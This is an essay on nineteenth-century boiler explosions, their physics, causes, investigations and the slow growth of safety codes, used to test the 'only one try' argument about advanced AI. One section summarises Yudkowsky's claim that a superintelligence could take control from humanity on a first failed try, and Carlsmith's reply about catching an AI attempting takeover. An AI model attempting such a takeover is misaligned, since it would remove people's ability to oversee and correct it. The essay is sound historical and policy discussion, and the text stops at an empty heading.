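# Steam Boiler Explosions, Safety Codes and the "Only One Try" Argument

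## High-pressure steam and the question it raises

A steam boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. Steam from boilers drove mine pumps in the eighteenth century, and also mills, ships and railways in the nineteenth. The early boilers worked at little more than atmospheric pressure and seldom exploded. After 1800, engineers in Britain and the United States began building boilers for much higher pressures, and explosions became common. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, cites an official American estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848 (IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society, *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). Over roughly a century, governments, insurers, steam users and engineering societies responded with inspection and then with written codes for building and running boilers.

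That history raises the question of whether any first-generation, high-energy technology has reached a mature safety code without catastrophic failures along the way. The question has become pressing because some researchers argue that people will not get the chance to learn from such failures with advanced AI, as engineers did with boilers.

### The boiler and its parts

The body of a boiler is its shell, which in the nineteenth century was often a cylinder of iron plates. Boilermakers joined the plates with rivets, metal pins that they passed through matching holes and hammered over at the end. Large, sound plates were still fairly new. According to Peter Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, the first boilers for Thomas Newcomen's pumping engines were made of riveted copper, iron was more common by the 1750s, and rolled iron plate became easy to buy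 only from about 1795.

In many land boilers the fire burned inside the shell, in a wide tube called a flue that ran through the water from end to end. John Bourne's *A Catechism of the Steam Engine*, a popular manual of the 1850s, describes the kind common in Cornwall. Smoke passed along the flue, then back around the sides and underneath the shell before it reached the chimney, so the water took heat from several surfaces.

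Water had to cover any plate that the fire heated, because the iron would otherwise soon overheat and weaken. A feed pump replaced the water that left as steam. The attendant judged the level by a water gauge, which came in two forms. One was a vertical row of small taps, which released water if they were below the water line and steam if they were above it. The other was an upright glass tube, open to the boiler at both ends, so that its water level matched the boiler's. Bourne says that most modern boilers had both gauges.

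The last part was the safety valve, a lid over a hole in the shell. A weight, often acting through a lever, held the lid down until the steam pressure was high enough to lift it and let steam escape. This worked only if nobody added to the weight, and Bartrip found that attendants quite often laid bricks on the valve to get more pressure. A factory inspector of the 1850s doubted that one engine man in ten understood the pressure at which he was working, and knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

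### From low pressure to high

Engines before 1800 got most of their force from a vacuum. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the pressure on the other side of the piston pushed the piston into the near-empty space. Atmospheric pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch (psi), so these engines could run on steam barely above that pressure. James Watt, whose engines dominated the last quarter of the eighteenth century, improved the method but kept the steam at low pressure.

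Estimates of early steam pressures vary. Francis Trevithick, in *Life of Richard Trevithick*, says a Watt engine got about 14 psi from the vacuum and only 2 or 3 psi from the steam. He was writing about his own father, Watt's rival, and had reason to stress the contrast between their engines. Leveson puts the steam in Watt's engines at 5 to 15 psi. Bartrip says that eighteenth-century boilers in general rarely worked above 10 psi.

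A high-pressure engine does without the vacuum. The steam pushes the piston and then escapes into the open air, so only its pressure above that of the atmosphere provides useful force, and weak steam is useless. Strong steam makes the engine smaller because it needs no condenser, pump or cistern of cold water. *Richard Trevithick*, a short biography on the website of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), explains that Trevithick, a Cornish mine engineer, wanted smaller engines that also burned less coal, since Cornwall had no coalfields and imported its coal at great expense. Watt thought strong steam too dangerous to be practical, but the patent that protected his business expired in 1800, and soon afterwards Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States had high-pressure engines at work.

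According to Bartrip, Trevithick and others used pressures above 30 psi from the early nineteenth century, and some went far higher. In 1802 Trevithick ran a small pumping engine at Coalbrookdale, in the English Midlands, in front of local engineers who doubted that its boiler could keep up steam for five minutes. The pressure rose from about 50 psi to 145 while they watched. Each square foot of boiler wall bears 1,440 pounds at 10 psi, 7,200 pounds at 50 psi and nearly 21,000 pounds at 145 psi. At higher pressure the water inside is also hotter and holds more energy, which a rupture releases almost at once.

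The first explosion happened in 1803 at Greenwich, near London. Trevithick inspected the wreck and described it in a letter of 1 October. The boiler was a cast-iron globe six feet across and about an inch thick. The boy in charge had gone off to catch eels and left a labourer to mind the engine. Somebody had fastened down the lever of the safety valve with a spanner. The labourer, finding that the engine ran too fast, stopped it without removing the spanner, so the steam had no way out and the boiler soon burst. Three people died on the spot and a fourth soon after. A piece of iron weighing about a quarter of a ton landed more than 125 yards away.

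Most of the themes of the later history already appear in Trevithick's letter. He blamed the explosion on the fastened valve and on damage from the Sunday before, when the boiler had glowed red hot and burnt its joints. In future he would fit two valves, add a mercury gauge that would blow out and release the steam if a valve stuck, and never again let the fire touch cast iron. The letter also reports a quarrel over what the accident meant. Watt's firm was telling customers that it had long known of strong steam and had judged the risk "too great to be left to careless enginemen", while Trevithick complained that his rivals were misreporting the explosion to ruin him. He wrote that no engine had stopped because of the accident and that he had orders for more than 700 horsepower.

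Leveson credits Watt's campaign and some well-publicised accidents with slowing the spread of high-pressure steam in England. The delay was short, and by the 1840s thousands of these boilers were at work in Britain. Recorded explosions there rose from two in the first decade of the century to 483 in the 1860s.

### The terms of the question

*First-generation* here means the period when people build and sell a technology without an established theory of how it fails. For high-pressure boilers, this period began with Trevithick and Evans and lasted beyond 1850, because, according to Leveson, engineers did not understand how steam forms in a boiler until well after the middle of the century. A power-station boiler from the 1950s is not first-generation, because its designers already had both a theory and a code.

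A technology is *high-energy* if a single unit holds or controls enough energy to kill several people when it fails. The Greenwich boiler meets this definition, unlike a hand loom.

A failure is *catastrophic* if it kills several people at once. An 1851 explosion at a Halifax mill that employed 34 people was catastrophic in this sense, killing 10 and injuring 20. It was also *survivable*, meaning that other people could still study it and try again. An *irretrievable* failure removes the chance of another attempt. However dreadful for those nearby, every boiler explosion on record was survivable in this sense.

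An engineering code is a written set of rules for materials, design, construction and testing, which becomes binding when a law or contract adopts it. It is *mature* when it is specific enough for an inspector to check, is enforced on most of the units in use, and is revised after failures expose a gap. Many early rules fell short. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended that every steamboat have two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and that boilers be pressure-tested like gun barrels. The proposals were specific, but the state legislature ignored them, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in *Invention & Technology* magazine. In 1838 Congress required inspection of steamboat boilers, but gave officials almost no means of stopping a boat that failed inspection.

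### Before, because of, or instead of

Even with its terms settled, the question can mean three things, which may have different answers: whether disasters came before rules, whether disasters were necessary to bring rules about, and whether the rules ended the disasters.

The dates make it fairly clear that deadly boiler explosions came before the rules. An explosion killed people at Greenwich in 1803, and a committee of the House of Commons first recommended boiler inspection, for passenger steamships only, in 1817. In the United States, the first deadly steamboat explosion came in 1816 and the first federal law 22 years later. This order does little by itself to prove that the explosions led to the rules.

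It is harder to say whether rules needed disasters, because that depends on what would have happened without them. Disasters might give rule-makers knowledge of what goes wrong and the political will to act on it. But people foresaw a good deal of what could go wrong. Watt objected to high-pressure steam before it had killed anyone. According to an early description on Grace's Guide, an archive of British industrial history, Trevithick first proposed to enclose the safety valve so that nobody could add weight to it. He then drilled a hole in the boiler and plugged it with lead, which would melt and let out the steam if the water fell too low. In 1827 the inventor Walter Hancock patented a boiler that would split rather than explode, so that passengers could ride safely on his steam carriages.

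But foresight of this kind often failed in use. Princeton University's *The Inconvenience of a Blow Up* (2012) records that the steam bus Hancock put on the road in 1831 was lost in an explosion. Safety valves and lead plugs became standard remedies, but Leveson observes that explosions kept increasing. She argues that this was because engineers did not know what happened inside the boiler and wrongly expected care and competence from owners who gained by overriding the safety devices. So some of the knowledge did have to come from failure, though not necessarily from disaster. In the 1830s, investigators from the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, burst boilers on purpose in an abandoned quarry.

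The better argument that disasters were necessary is that it took them to create political will. Philadelphia had written proposals a year after the first American steamboat deaths, but Congress did not act until 1838, when the packet *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati with more than three hundred people aboard, of whom 117 survived.

Showing that rules ended the disasters would require a fall in deaths that nothing else explains. Leveson points to 1905, when boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, and credits the difference to standards that Britain had enforced and America had not. But the two countries did not run the same number of boilers, and the raw totals don't adjust for exposure, meaning how much the boilers were used.

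### The "only one try" claim

Much of engineering has advanced through failures that people survived. A boiler bursts, somebody examines the pieces, and the next boiler is better. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that this process will not work for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Its builders must succeed on the first critical try, the first time they run a system that could take control from humanity if it tried, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to make a second attempt. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries. His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) contrasts an engineer who can simply build another toaster with the makers of a space probe, who cannot walk over and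 fix it after launch. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, adds that tests on weaker systems happen under the wrong conditions, since a weak system has no real opportunity to seize power. Others dispute how much follows from this argument. Joe Carlsmith replies in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that developers will still learn from lesser failures, for instance if they catch an AI attempting a takeover.

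### Why boilers are a fair test

People debating AI alignment already use the steam engine as a measure of how hard the problem might be. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, uses it to represent the easy end of the range, whereas *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that humanity would probably fail even at that level of difficulty. Neither use depends on what happened to boilers, but there are good reasons to examine that history.

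The record spans a full century, from Greenwich to the figures for 1905, and covers several countries that treated boilers differently. British law dealt with boilers on trains from 1840 and on passenger steamships from 1851, but a mill owner could install one beneath a crowded factory without official inspection. Congress passed a stronger steamboat law in 1852 but did not extend it to locomotives or factory boilers. France required steamboat boilers to carry fusible alloys, which were meant to melt at a set temperature and give warning or release the steam. Private associations and insurers also inspected boilers. One can therefore compare public inspection, private inspection and no inspection, sometimes within the same country and decade.

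Boilers were also about as well suited to learning from failure as a technology can be. There were many separate boilers, an explosion wrecked one building or one boat, and other owners could read about it in the newspaper. If engineers still needed many explosions to work out each safety rule, that is a reason to doubt that people will get a harder technology right on the first try. But if engineers knew the rule early and nobody would adopt it, the obstacle was adoption rather than knowledge, and more explosions were a harmful way to overcome it.

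The figures for the early decades are unreliable because nobody in Britain kept a full register. Bartrip warns that those for the first half of the century are almost certainly far too low. His table gives three deaths from boiler explosions for 1800 to 1809, but Trevithick's letter reports four at Greenwich alone.

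## How a boiler bursts

A boiler bursts when the steam puts more stress on some part of it than that part can bear, either because the pressure has risen or because the metal has weakened. Marten, the chief engineer of a boiler insurance company in the English Midlands, wrote in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) that weakening was far more common. In many of the cases he collected, the boiler gave way at its ordinary working pressure.

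### The pull in the plate

Take a cylindrical shell of diameter D and wall thickness t, with steam inside at a pressure p above that of the outside air. Imagine cutting a length L of it in half lengthwise. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force of p × D × L, the pressure times the area of the opening. Only the metal along the two cut edges holds them together, and its area is 2 × t × L. Dividing the force by this area gives the hoop stress, the pull around the circumference:

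hoop stress = (p × D) / (2 × t)

The length cancels out, so a long boiler is no weaker than a short one. But a boiler of twice the diameter needs plate twice as thick to withstand the same pressure. The formula holds if the wall is thin compared with the diameter.

Steam also pushes the ends of the boiler apart. That force is p × πD²/4, and a ring of metal with an area of about πDt resists it. The resulting stress is (p × D) / (4 × t), half the hoop stress. A plain cylinder therefore tends to split along its length, and its lengthwise seams need to be twice as strong as the seams that run around it.

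Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries used a fairly standard boiler. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe it as 42 inches in diameter and 32 feet long, with two flues and a shell of quarter-inch wrought iron. At a working pressure of 110 psi, the hoop stress in the shell is 110 × 42 / (2 × 0.25), or 9,240 psi.

William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer, pulled plates and riveted joints apart in the late 1830s and found that good wrought-iron plate broke at about 50,000 psi. A boiler was weaker than this at its joints, because the boilermaker had to punch holes in the plate for the rivets. Fairbairn rated a joint with one row of rivets at 56 per cent of the strength of solid plate, and a joint with two rows at 70 per cent.

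The table applies his figures to the steamboat boiler. The last column is the factor of safety, the bursting pressure divided by the working pressure of 110 psi.

| Condition of the shell | Bursting pressure | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Solid plate, no seam | 595 psi | 5.4 |
| Lengthwise seam, two rows of rivets | 417 psi | 3.8 |
| Lengthwise seam, one row of rivets | 333 psi | 3.0 |
| One row of rivets, metal corroded to half its thickness | 167 psi | 1.5 |

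Contemporary estimates were similar. Scientific American judged that a 40-inch boiler of quarter-inch iron should have held 300 psi if all its parts had been sound, which corresponds to a hoop stress of 24,000 psi.

A blocked safety valve removes the limit on pressure but does not weaken the metal. The sound single-riveted boiler can take another 223 psi before it bursts, while the corroded one can take only another 57 psi. A boiler that survived having a brick placed on its valve when new might therefore burst if someone did the same ten years later.

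### Why a rupture becomes an explosion

Water boils at 212°F at atmospheric pressure, but in a boiler at 110 psi the higher pressure raises its boiling point to about 344°F. If the shell splits and the pressure drops, the water is suddenly far above its boiling point, and part of it flashes into steam throughout its volume. The heat for this comes from the remaining water, which cools to 212°F.

In 1863 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, argued that the steam already in the boiler contributes very little to an explosion. As that steam escapes, the pressure falls and the water gives off more steam, which also escapes, until the pressure reaches atmospheric. Airy relied on a trial in which the fire was removed from a locomotive boiler at four atmospheres, and an eighth of its water boiled away as the pressure fell. Robert Thurston, an American engineering professor who reviewed this work in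 his *Manual of Steam-Boilers* (1888), gave the example of a marine boiler that held less than 250 pounds of steam and nearly 40,000 pounds of water. A pound of the steam held about ten times as much usable energy as a pound of the water, but the water held most of the total because there was so much more of it.

Flashing also explains why a split spreads. In a hot boiler, new steam keeps up the pressure behind the crack. Marten adds that the first tear upsets the balance of forces in the shell, so the same pressure does more to extend it. If a vessel full of cold water cracks, a little water spurts out, the pressure collapses and the crack stops. This makes a hydrostatic test fairly safe. An inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps the pressure above the working level, and if the shell fails, it does not explode.

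The physicists William Rankine and Rudolf Clausius worked out how much energy the hot water can release. Each pound of it can do work equal to

J × T₂ × (T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂))

where T₁ and T₂ are the starting and final temperatures in Fahrenheit degrees above absolute zero, and J, the work equivalent of one unit of heat, is 772 foot-pounds. (A foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot.) For the steamboat boiler T₁ is 804 and T₂ is 672, which gives about 8,900 foot-pounds for each pound of water.

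The shell encloses about 308 cubic feet. If half of that is water, the water weighs some 8,600 pounds and can release about 76 million foot-pounds of energy. About a seventh of it would turn to steam, which at atmospheric pressure fills some 30,000 cubic feet, about a hundred times the volume of the boiler. Thurston put the energy of gunpowder at 250,000 foot-pounds per pound, so one boiler can release as much energy as roughly 300 pounds of gunpowder. Steamboats carried as many as seven such boilers side by side, equivalent to about a ton of gunpowder, and Marten knew of cases of up to five neighbouring boilers exploding together. Burning a gallon of petrol releases more energy than one boiler does, but not normally in an instant.

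Thurston calculated how high this energy could throw various boilers if it all went into lifting them. Babcock & Wilcox's *Steam*, an 1889 manufacturer's catalogue, gives his figure for a two-flue boiler as about two and a half miles. In real explosions, most of the energy went into tearing iron, wrecking buildings and pushing air aside.

Babcock & Wilcox quoted such figures to sell a different design, the water-tube boiler. It divides the water among many narrow tubes so that a rupture releases only a little at a time. Thurston describes one that ran nearly dry until a tube burst. The repair cost $15, and the works were running again the next day. His source was George Babcock, who had a commercial interest in the comparison, but the physics supports it.

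### Low water and overheated plate

Boiling water keeps a plate close to the water's temperature, even with a fire on the other side. Steam carries heat away much less well. If the water falls below the top of a flue, the exposed iron may glow red, and Thurston says that iron at a bright red heat has less than a quarter of its ordinary strength. By Fairbairn's figures, a single-riveted seam at that heat would fail at a stress of less than 7,000 psi. The ordinary working pressure puts a stress of 9,240 psi on the steamboat boiler's lengthwise seams, so any of them that got this hot would give way.

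On the western rivers, steamboat machinery made low water hard to avoid. Langlois and colleagues explain that the early feed pumps ran off the shaft that drove the paddle wheels, so they stopped whenever a boat stopped at a landing. The crew kept the fires going to have steam for departure, and the water level fell while passengers boarded. Most explosions happened at or near the docks.

Refilling the boiler brought a further danger, because hot metal could quickly turn the incoming water to steam. Thurston calculated that a 375-pound plate, overheated by 1,000°F, stored about 32 million foot-pounds of energy, roughly half of what the steam and water in a locomotive boiler normally held. The danger depended on how fast that heat reached the water. In three trials, Thurston heated an empty boiler red hot and pumped water in. The first produced a vacuum, the second a surge of pressure that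 the safety valve relieved, and the third an explosion that destroyed the boiler and its brickwork. In 1811 Captain Bunker of the steamboat *Hope* found that a drunken fireman had let both boilers run dry. When he refilled them, they crackled but did not explode, and he continued up the river.

The plate could also overheat when the boiler was full of water. Minerals in the water left a crust, called scale, on the heated surfaces, and under a thick layer the iron could become nearly as hot as the fire. The softened plate then usually bulged outwards, a little further each day. Sometimes the scale cracked first and let water through to the hot iron. The water flashed into steam, which tore off more scale and could drive the whole plate down into the fire. Thurston thought such explosions especially destructive because the boiler was full.

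Anyone watching a working gauge could see that the water was low. An inspector who visited on another day would learn little about it unless the plates were already burnt. He could see and measure a bulge, but somebody had to act on it. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* ran for 48 hours up the Mississippi to Vicksburg with one boiler bulging and leaking, according to ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*. Thomson (2013) writes in *Learning from Ignorance* that workmen cut out the bulged section and riveted on a patch of thinner plate. The hoop-stress formula implies that the patch was under greater stress than the plate around it. The boat then took on more than 2,000 people, mostly released Union prisoners. It exploded three days later, probably killing over 1,500 of them. The official enquiry blamed the bad repair, low water, and the rolling of the overloaded boat,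 which left parts of the boilers dry and then suddenly cooled them.

### Overpressure

Marten insisted that pressure usually climbs gradually to the bursting point, even though the explosion itself is sudden. So even if the safety valve is stuck or weighted down, there is time to notice the rise if the boiler has a pressure gauge and somebody reads it. An inspector could test the valve and check its weight, but he could not stop anyone from adding more after he left.

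A boiler's gauge does not show every dangerous pressure. Steam entering a pipe that contains cold water can condense so abruptly that it leaves a vacuum, and the water rushes in and strikes the metal like a hammer. Thurston examined eight-inch pipes that had cracked this way in a system whose steam never exceeded about 60 psi. Extending the cracks took far more pressure than that, and he concluded that the blows had reached roughly 1,000 psi.

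### Flues and flat surfaces

Pressure makes a cylindrical shell rounder, because it pushes outwards equally on all sides. A flue has the pressure on its outside. If it is slightly flattened, the steam flattens it further, and it can fold up long before the stress reaches the breaking strength of the iron. In modern theory, a long, thin, perfectly round tube collapses at a pressure of

2E / (1 − ν²) × (t/D)³

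where E is the stiffness of the metal, about 28 million psi for wrought iron, and ν is about 0.3. A quarter-inch flue 15 inches across should therefore survive up to about 285 psi. Because the thickness is cubed, corrosion to an eighth of an inch divides that by eight, to about 36 psi, well below the working pressure. Thinning that halves the strength of a shell can therefore ruin a flue. Overheating also makes the iron less stiff. The collapse itself may come without notice, but a flue that is already out of round shows up if an inspector measures it across in several directions.

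Flat plates have to bend under pressure, while a curved shell carries it as a simple pull along the metal. At 110 psi the push on a 42-inch flat end is about 150,000 pounds, less whatever the flues take up. Designers tied flat surfaces together with stays, iron rods running between the surfaces, so the boiler's safety depended on them. The boiler described in *Scientific American* had lost one of its ends. A single rod seven-eighths of an inch thick held the middle of that end, and even a good iron rod of that size breaks at about 30,000 pounds. At 100 psi the push on the end was over 125,000 pounds, so most of the load fell on the angle iron around the rim, which turned out to be unsound.

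Damage from bending also builds up over time. Marten describes the haystack boilers of Staffordshire, domes up to 20 feet across, whose bottoms sprang up and down with every change of pressure. This bent the iron at the bottom corner back and forth until it cracked, as a wire does. The maker of a boiler that burst at Wednesbury in 1862 had left a flat ring about a foot wide around an otherwise arched bottom, so all the movement fell on the angle iron next to the ring. The bottom tore off all the way round and stayed on the firegrate, while the rest of the boiler flew into the air. An inspector could have recognised the bad shape from a drawing and counted missing stays, but the crack in the corner was harder to find.

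### Corrosion, grooving and hidden cracks

Rust usually thins a boiler unevenly. It eats pits into the plate, and where damp brickwork touches the outside, it can thin a patch that stays hidden until someone removes the bricks. A small, deep pit often gives warning by leaking while the surrounding metal is still strong. A groove along a seam is more dangerous because it can weaken several feet of plate before it leaks.

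Grooves formed at seams because of the way boilermakers joined the plates. In a lap seam one plate overlaps the next, so the two do not pull in quite the same line. Steam pressure pulls them toward the same line, which bends the metal beside the overlap. By a simple calculation, this bending can add as much as three times the average stress to one face of the plate, though in practice the joint gives a little and reduces this. Every time the crew raised steam and let it down, the plate flexed in the same place. Fine cracks opened, water got in and rusted the fresh metal, and the next flexing opened the cracks further.

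Uneven heating added to these strains. Hot iron expands, and if cooler plates hold it in place, it is squeezed and they are stretched. If the iron has no room to expand, a temperature difference of 100°F produces a stress of about 18,000 psi, nearly twice what the steam causes in the steamboat boiler. A pressure gauge does not register this stress, and it disappears when the boiler is cold. Babcock & Wilcox blamed such strains for most cases in which a boiler passed an inspector's test and soon burst at a lower pressure. The company was advertising a boiler that it said avoided them, but the study of fatigue has since shown that repeated strain of either kind does crack metal.

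The worst place for a crack was inside the lap, on the face that the other plate covered. Thomson says that nineteenth-century inspectors had only their eyes for finding cracks, though they also tapped plates with a hammer and listened for a dull note. Neither method was likely to reveal a hairline crack between two layers of iron. Dyes that make surface cracks visible came into use only in the 1940s, and ultrasonic inspection, which can find flaws below the surface, spread later.

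A hydrostatic test could burst a badly cracked seam, but passing one showed only that the boiler could hold the test pressure that day. If the steamboat boiler had lost half its thickness at the seam, it would still pass a test at 165 psi, one and a half times its working pressure, because it would not burst until 167 psi. It could then go back into service with the crack still growing.

By 1888 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, an American insurer, had found 24,944 fractures at or near the seams of the boilers it examined. Babcock & Wilcox report that 11,259 of these were dangerous when found. Inspections could also miss defects. In March 1905 an old boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through the roof, and the collapse and fire killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a "hidden defect" in the boiler, which had been inspected the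 previous December.

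## How engineers found the causes of explosions

The investigators at Brockton in 1905 looked for a flaw in the metal. Many people before them had looked for another force inside the boiler, because the damage seemed too great for steam alone. Marten explains that the earliest boilers were so badly made that nobody wondered why they burst. Once high-pressure steam came in and makers built stronger boilers to hold it, explosions did tremendous damage, and people began to think that steam could sometimes detonate.

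They were right to look for another source of energy, but it was 1863 before Airy identified it as the hot water.

### Gas, electricity and flashing steam

Some engineers believed that steam split into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the mixture then exploded. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a thesis on American steamboat safety, reports that witnesses of explosions described a mysterious blue flame. Red-hot iron does take oxygen from steam and leave hydrogen, but hydrogen cannot explode by itself, and the iron keeps the oxygen. Marten objected that the gases would have to separate and then recombine in the same vessel, with nothing new to cause the change.

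Electricity was another suspected cause. The American magazine *The Manufacturer and Builder* was still arguing against this theory in March 1872, according to a listing in HeatingHelp's *Boiler Explosions*.

Others blamed cold feed water. They reasoned that if the water fell low, the exposed iron would glow and heat the steam around it far above the temperature of the water below. Fresh water would then turn to steam too quickly for a safety valve to release it. James Renwick, a professor in New York, thought that even opening the valve could cause this, because the drop in pressure would make the water foam up against the hot iron. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young Philadelphia professor, wrote in 1831 that opening the valve by hand "may be the very means of producing an explosion". An attendant who believed this might well hesitate to open the valve when he needed to.

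Marten describes another theory, in which steam that had stood still overheated and then caused a burst of evaporation when somebody opened a valve and stirred it. Its supporters pointed out that boilers often exploded just as an engine restarted after a stop. But a steamboat's feed pump had usually been idle during the stop, so low water explains the pattern without any special property of steam.

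### The Franklin Institute experiments

In 1830 the Franklin Institute appointed a committee of seventeen, chaired by the chemist William Keating, to study boiler explosions. The committee planned only to send out questionnaires, because the Institute's donors had just paid for a costly series of waterpower experiments. After the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis, Congress had asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, how to prevent such accidents. Ingham hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. In August he read about the Institute's inquiry in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. Bache drew up a list of experiments and estimated that they would cost about $1,500. According to *Invention & Technology*, the federal government had never before advanced money for private research.

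Bache supervised the work, which ran from 1831 to 1836. His group built two small boilers: a glass cylinder 14 inches long, through which they could watch the water boil, and an iron cylinder three feet long, set in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers for the water and the steam, and a gauge for comparing the apparent water level with the true one. Measuring the temperature inside a boiler was difficult because the pressure could break a thermometer or squeeze it and distort the reading. French scientists had solved this by putting their thermometers inside sealed gun barrels.

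The experimenters found no sign that water split into explosive gases. They also tested the feed-water theory by injecting water into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam, and the pressure fell. The more water they added, the further the pressure fell, because the water absorbed heat from the steam as it evaporated.

Water could, however, produce dangerous pressure if it touched red-hot iron. Walter Johnson, the chemist who led the Institute's work on boiler metals, plunged hot iron into water and found that nine pounds of iron made about a pound of steam. He calculated that this could produce 906 psi in a typical boiler. That must be close to the worst case, because the two flues of a Mississippi steamboat boiler, which weighed roughly 2,500 pounds, would have to glow from end to end and transfer their heat to the water before any steam escaped. Low water normally uncovered only the tops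 of the flues. Still, Johnson's result supported part of the old theory, and Thurston later destroyed a boiler this way, though only on the third attempt.

In the quarry outside Philadelphia, the group slowly raised the pressure in a boiler until it exploded. Steamboat men on the western rivers had believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could make a boiler explode. The test showed that ordinary steam pressure was enough.

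Other experiments showed that the taps attendants used to check the water level were inaccurate. A contributor to *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a discussion on a mariners' forum, explains that water leaving a high-pressure boiler flashes into steam at the tap, so it takes experience to tell whether the tap is drawing water or steam. The committee preferred a glass tube, as long as the crew kept it free of sediment. But Langlois and colleagues say that glass gauges became practical only around 1850, when makers had a glass that steam did not cloud.

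Fusible plates had a less obvious fault, which no one understood when French law made the plates compulsory. These thin sheets of lead and tin alloy covered a hole in the boiler. In 1831 Bache wrote that people could rely on them "confidently", but his experiments then showed that steam pressure could force some of the metal out of the alloy as it softened. The remaining metal had a different composition and might not melt at the intended temperature. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a tube, where heat could reach it but pressure could not.

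Johnson's group spent several years measuring how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper, which nobody in America had attempted before. The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837. It recommended a system for inspecting and certifying boilers, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for ignoring them. It also agreed with the common belief that negligent and incompetent engineers caused many explosions.

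Few of those engineers read the report. It appeared in instalments in the Institute's journal, and Congress printed it as the US Department of the Treasury's *Letter from the Secretary of the Treasury*, but there were only 500 separate copies. Langlois and colleagues found that people debating how to reform the 1838 steamboat law were still confused about the causes of explosions. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, began a new study. His 1849 report had an edition of 10,000 copies and reprinted long extracts from the Institute's work, which was by then more than ten years old.

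Langlois and colleagues think 1849 was arguably a turning point in popular understanding. They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. If the research made much difference before 1849, it must have been through a few readers, perhaps boilermakers who subscribed to the journal. The research did not settle the subject for Congress, which set up another commission on the causes of explosions in 1873. Its report came out in 1878 as the House Committee on Commerce's *Steam-boiler explosions*.

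### Marten's index of 1,046 explosions

Experiments could show what was able to burst a boiler, but somebody had to collect cases to learn what usually did. Marten began collecting them because he wanted to base his opinions on facts and had great trouble finding any. He followed the Franklin Institute's example and gathered every record he could from inquests, inspectors' reports and engineering papers. In August 1866 he presented the Institution of Mechanical Engineers with a handwritten index of 1,046 explosions since the start of the century, which had killed 4,076 people and injured 2,903. For each explosion he gave the place, the type and size of the boiler, the supposed cause and where to read more, as far as he knew them.

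| Cause that Marten assigned | Explosions | Share of classified cases |
|---|---|---|
| Worn-out or corroded boiler | 145 | 22% |
| Excess pressure, from blocked or overweighted valves or other carelessness | 137 | 21% |
| Faulty construction, missing stays or neglected repairs | 125 | 19% |
| Collapse of a flue, usually because it was too weak | 119 | 18% |
| Low water, scale, or brickwork that let flame reach dry plate | 114 | 18% |
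| Outside causes, such as lightning or fire | 9 | 1% |
| Too uncertain to classify | 397 | – |

Marine boilers accounted for 320 of the explosions. Another 141 were Cornish and similar boilers with the fire inside, 120 were locomotive boilers and others with many small tubes, and 116 were plain cylinders with the fire underneath. Older shapes such as the haystack accounted for 64, and portable, heating and ironworks boilers for 53. Marten could not classify the remaining 232 because they had not been described well enough.

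The index is a poor guide to how often each type exploded. Marten thought that perhaps no boiler had exploded more than the haystack, but most haystacks stood alone at collieries, where an explosion seldom did enough harm to attract attention. He probably also missed many of the milder explosions, because he recorded more deaths than injuries, whereas the British parliamentary figures for 1800 to 1869 show 1,565 deaths and 2,032 injuries. His death toll is much higher than the parliamentary one, which suggests that he included steamboat disasters from abroad.

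The causes Marten recorded need similar caution, because he himself had no doubt that many were wrong. He also gave each explosion a single cause, although an explosion could have two, such as corrosion and a safety valve held down by a brick.

No single cause dominates the table. Bernhardt argues that Bache's committee had come to see heat as the root of explosions and directed its experiments towards a device that would detect it. But in Marten's index, the category for low water, scale and bad brickwork covers fewer than a fifth of the classified cases. The boilers on western steamboats, whose pumps stopped at every landing, may well have overheated more often than those in British factories. Still, a heat detector would have done little for a boiler that was rusting through. About 60 per cent of the classified explosions came from wear, bad construction or weak flues, which an inspector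 had at least some chance of finding while the boiler was cold.

### The first rent

Marten thought investigators often went wrong because they confused the start of an explosion with what followed. Nothing that happens after the first rent can have caused the explosion. An investigator needed to know the boiler's condition just before the explosion, where the first rent opened, which way it ran and what the broken edges looked like.

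Engineers who reasoned backwards from where the pieces landed could end up examining the wrong side of the boiler. In 1864 an upright boiler exploded at West Bromwich and blew out the lower part of one side. The two pieces landed behind the boiler, opposite the side they had come from. Marten traced the first rent to corrosion at the bottom. The tear then ran up the seams and around the fittings until it reached a sound seam higher up. The loose plates swung on this seam as if on a hinge, pulled the boiler over, then broke off and flew away in the direction they were moving at that moment.

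Plain cylinders usually left a simpler pattern. The first tear tended to open along a lengthwise seam above the fire, where scale had let the plate overheat. It ran in both directions until it met sound seams, then turned and ran around the shell. The middle opened out flat and the two ends flew off in opposite directions. Someone who had seen this a few times could go straight to the seam over the fire and check for burnt edges and loose rivets.

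### Why inquests taught so little

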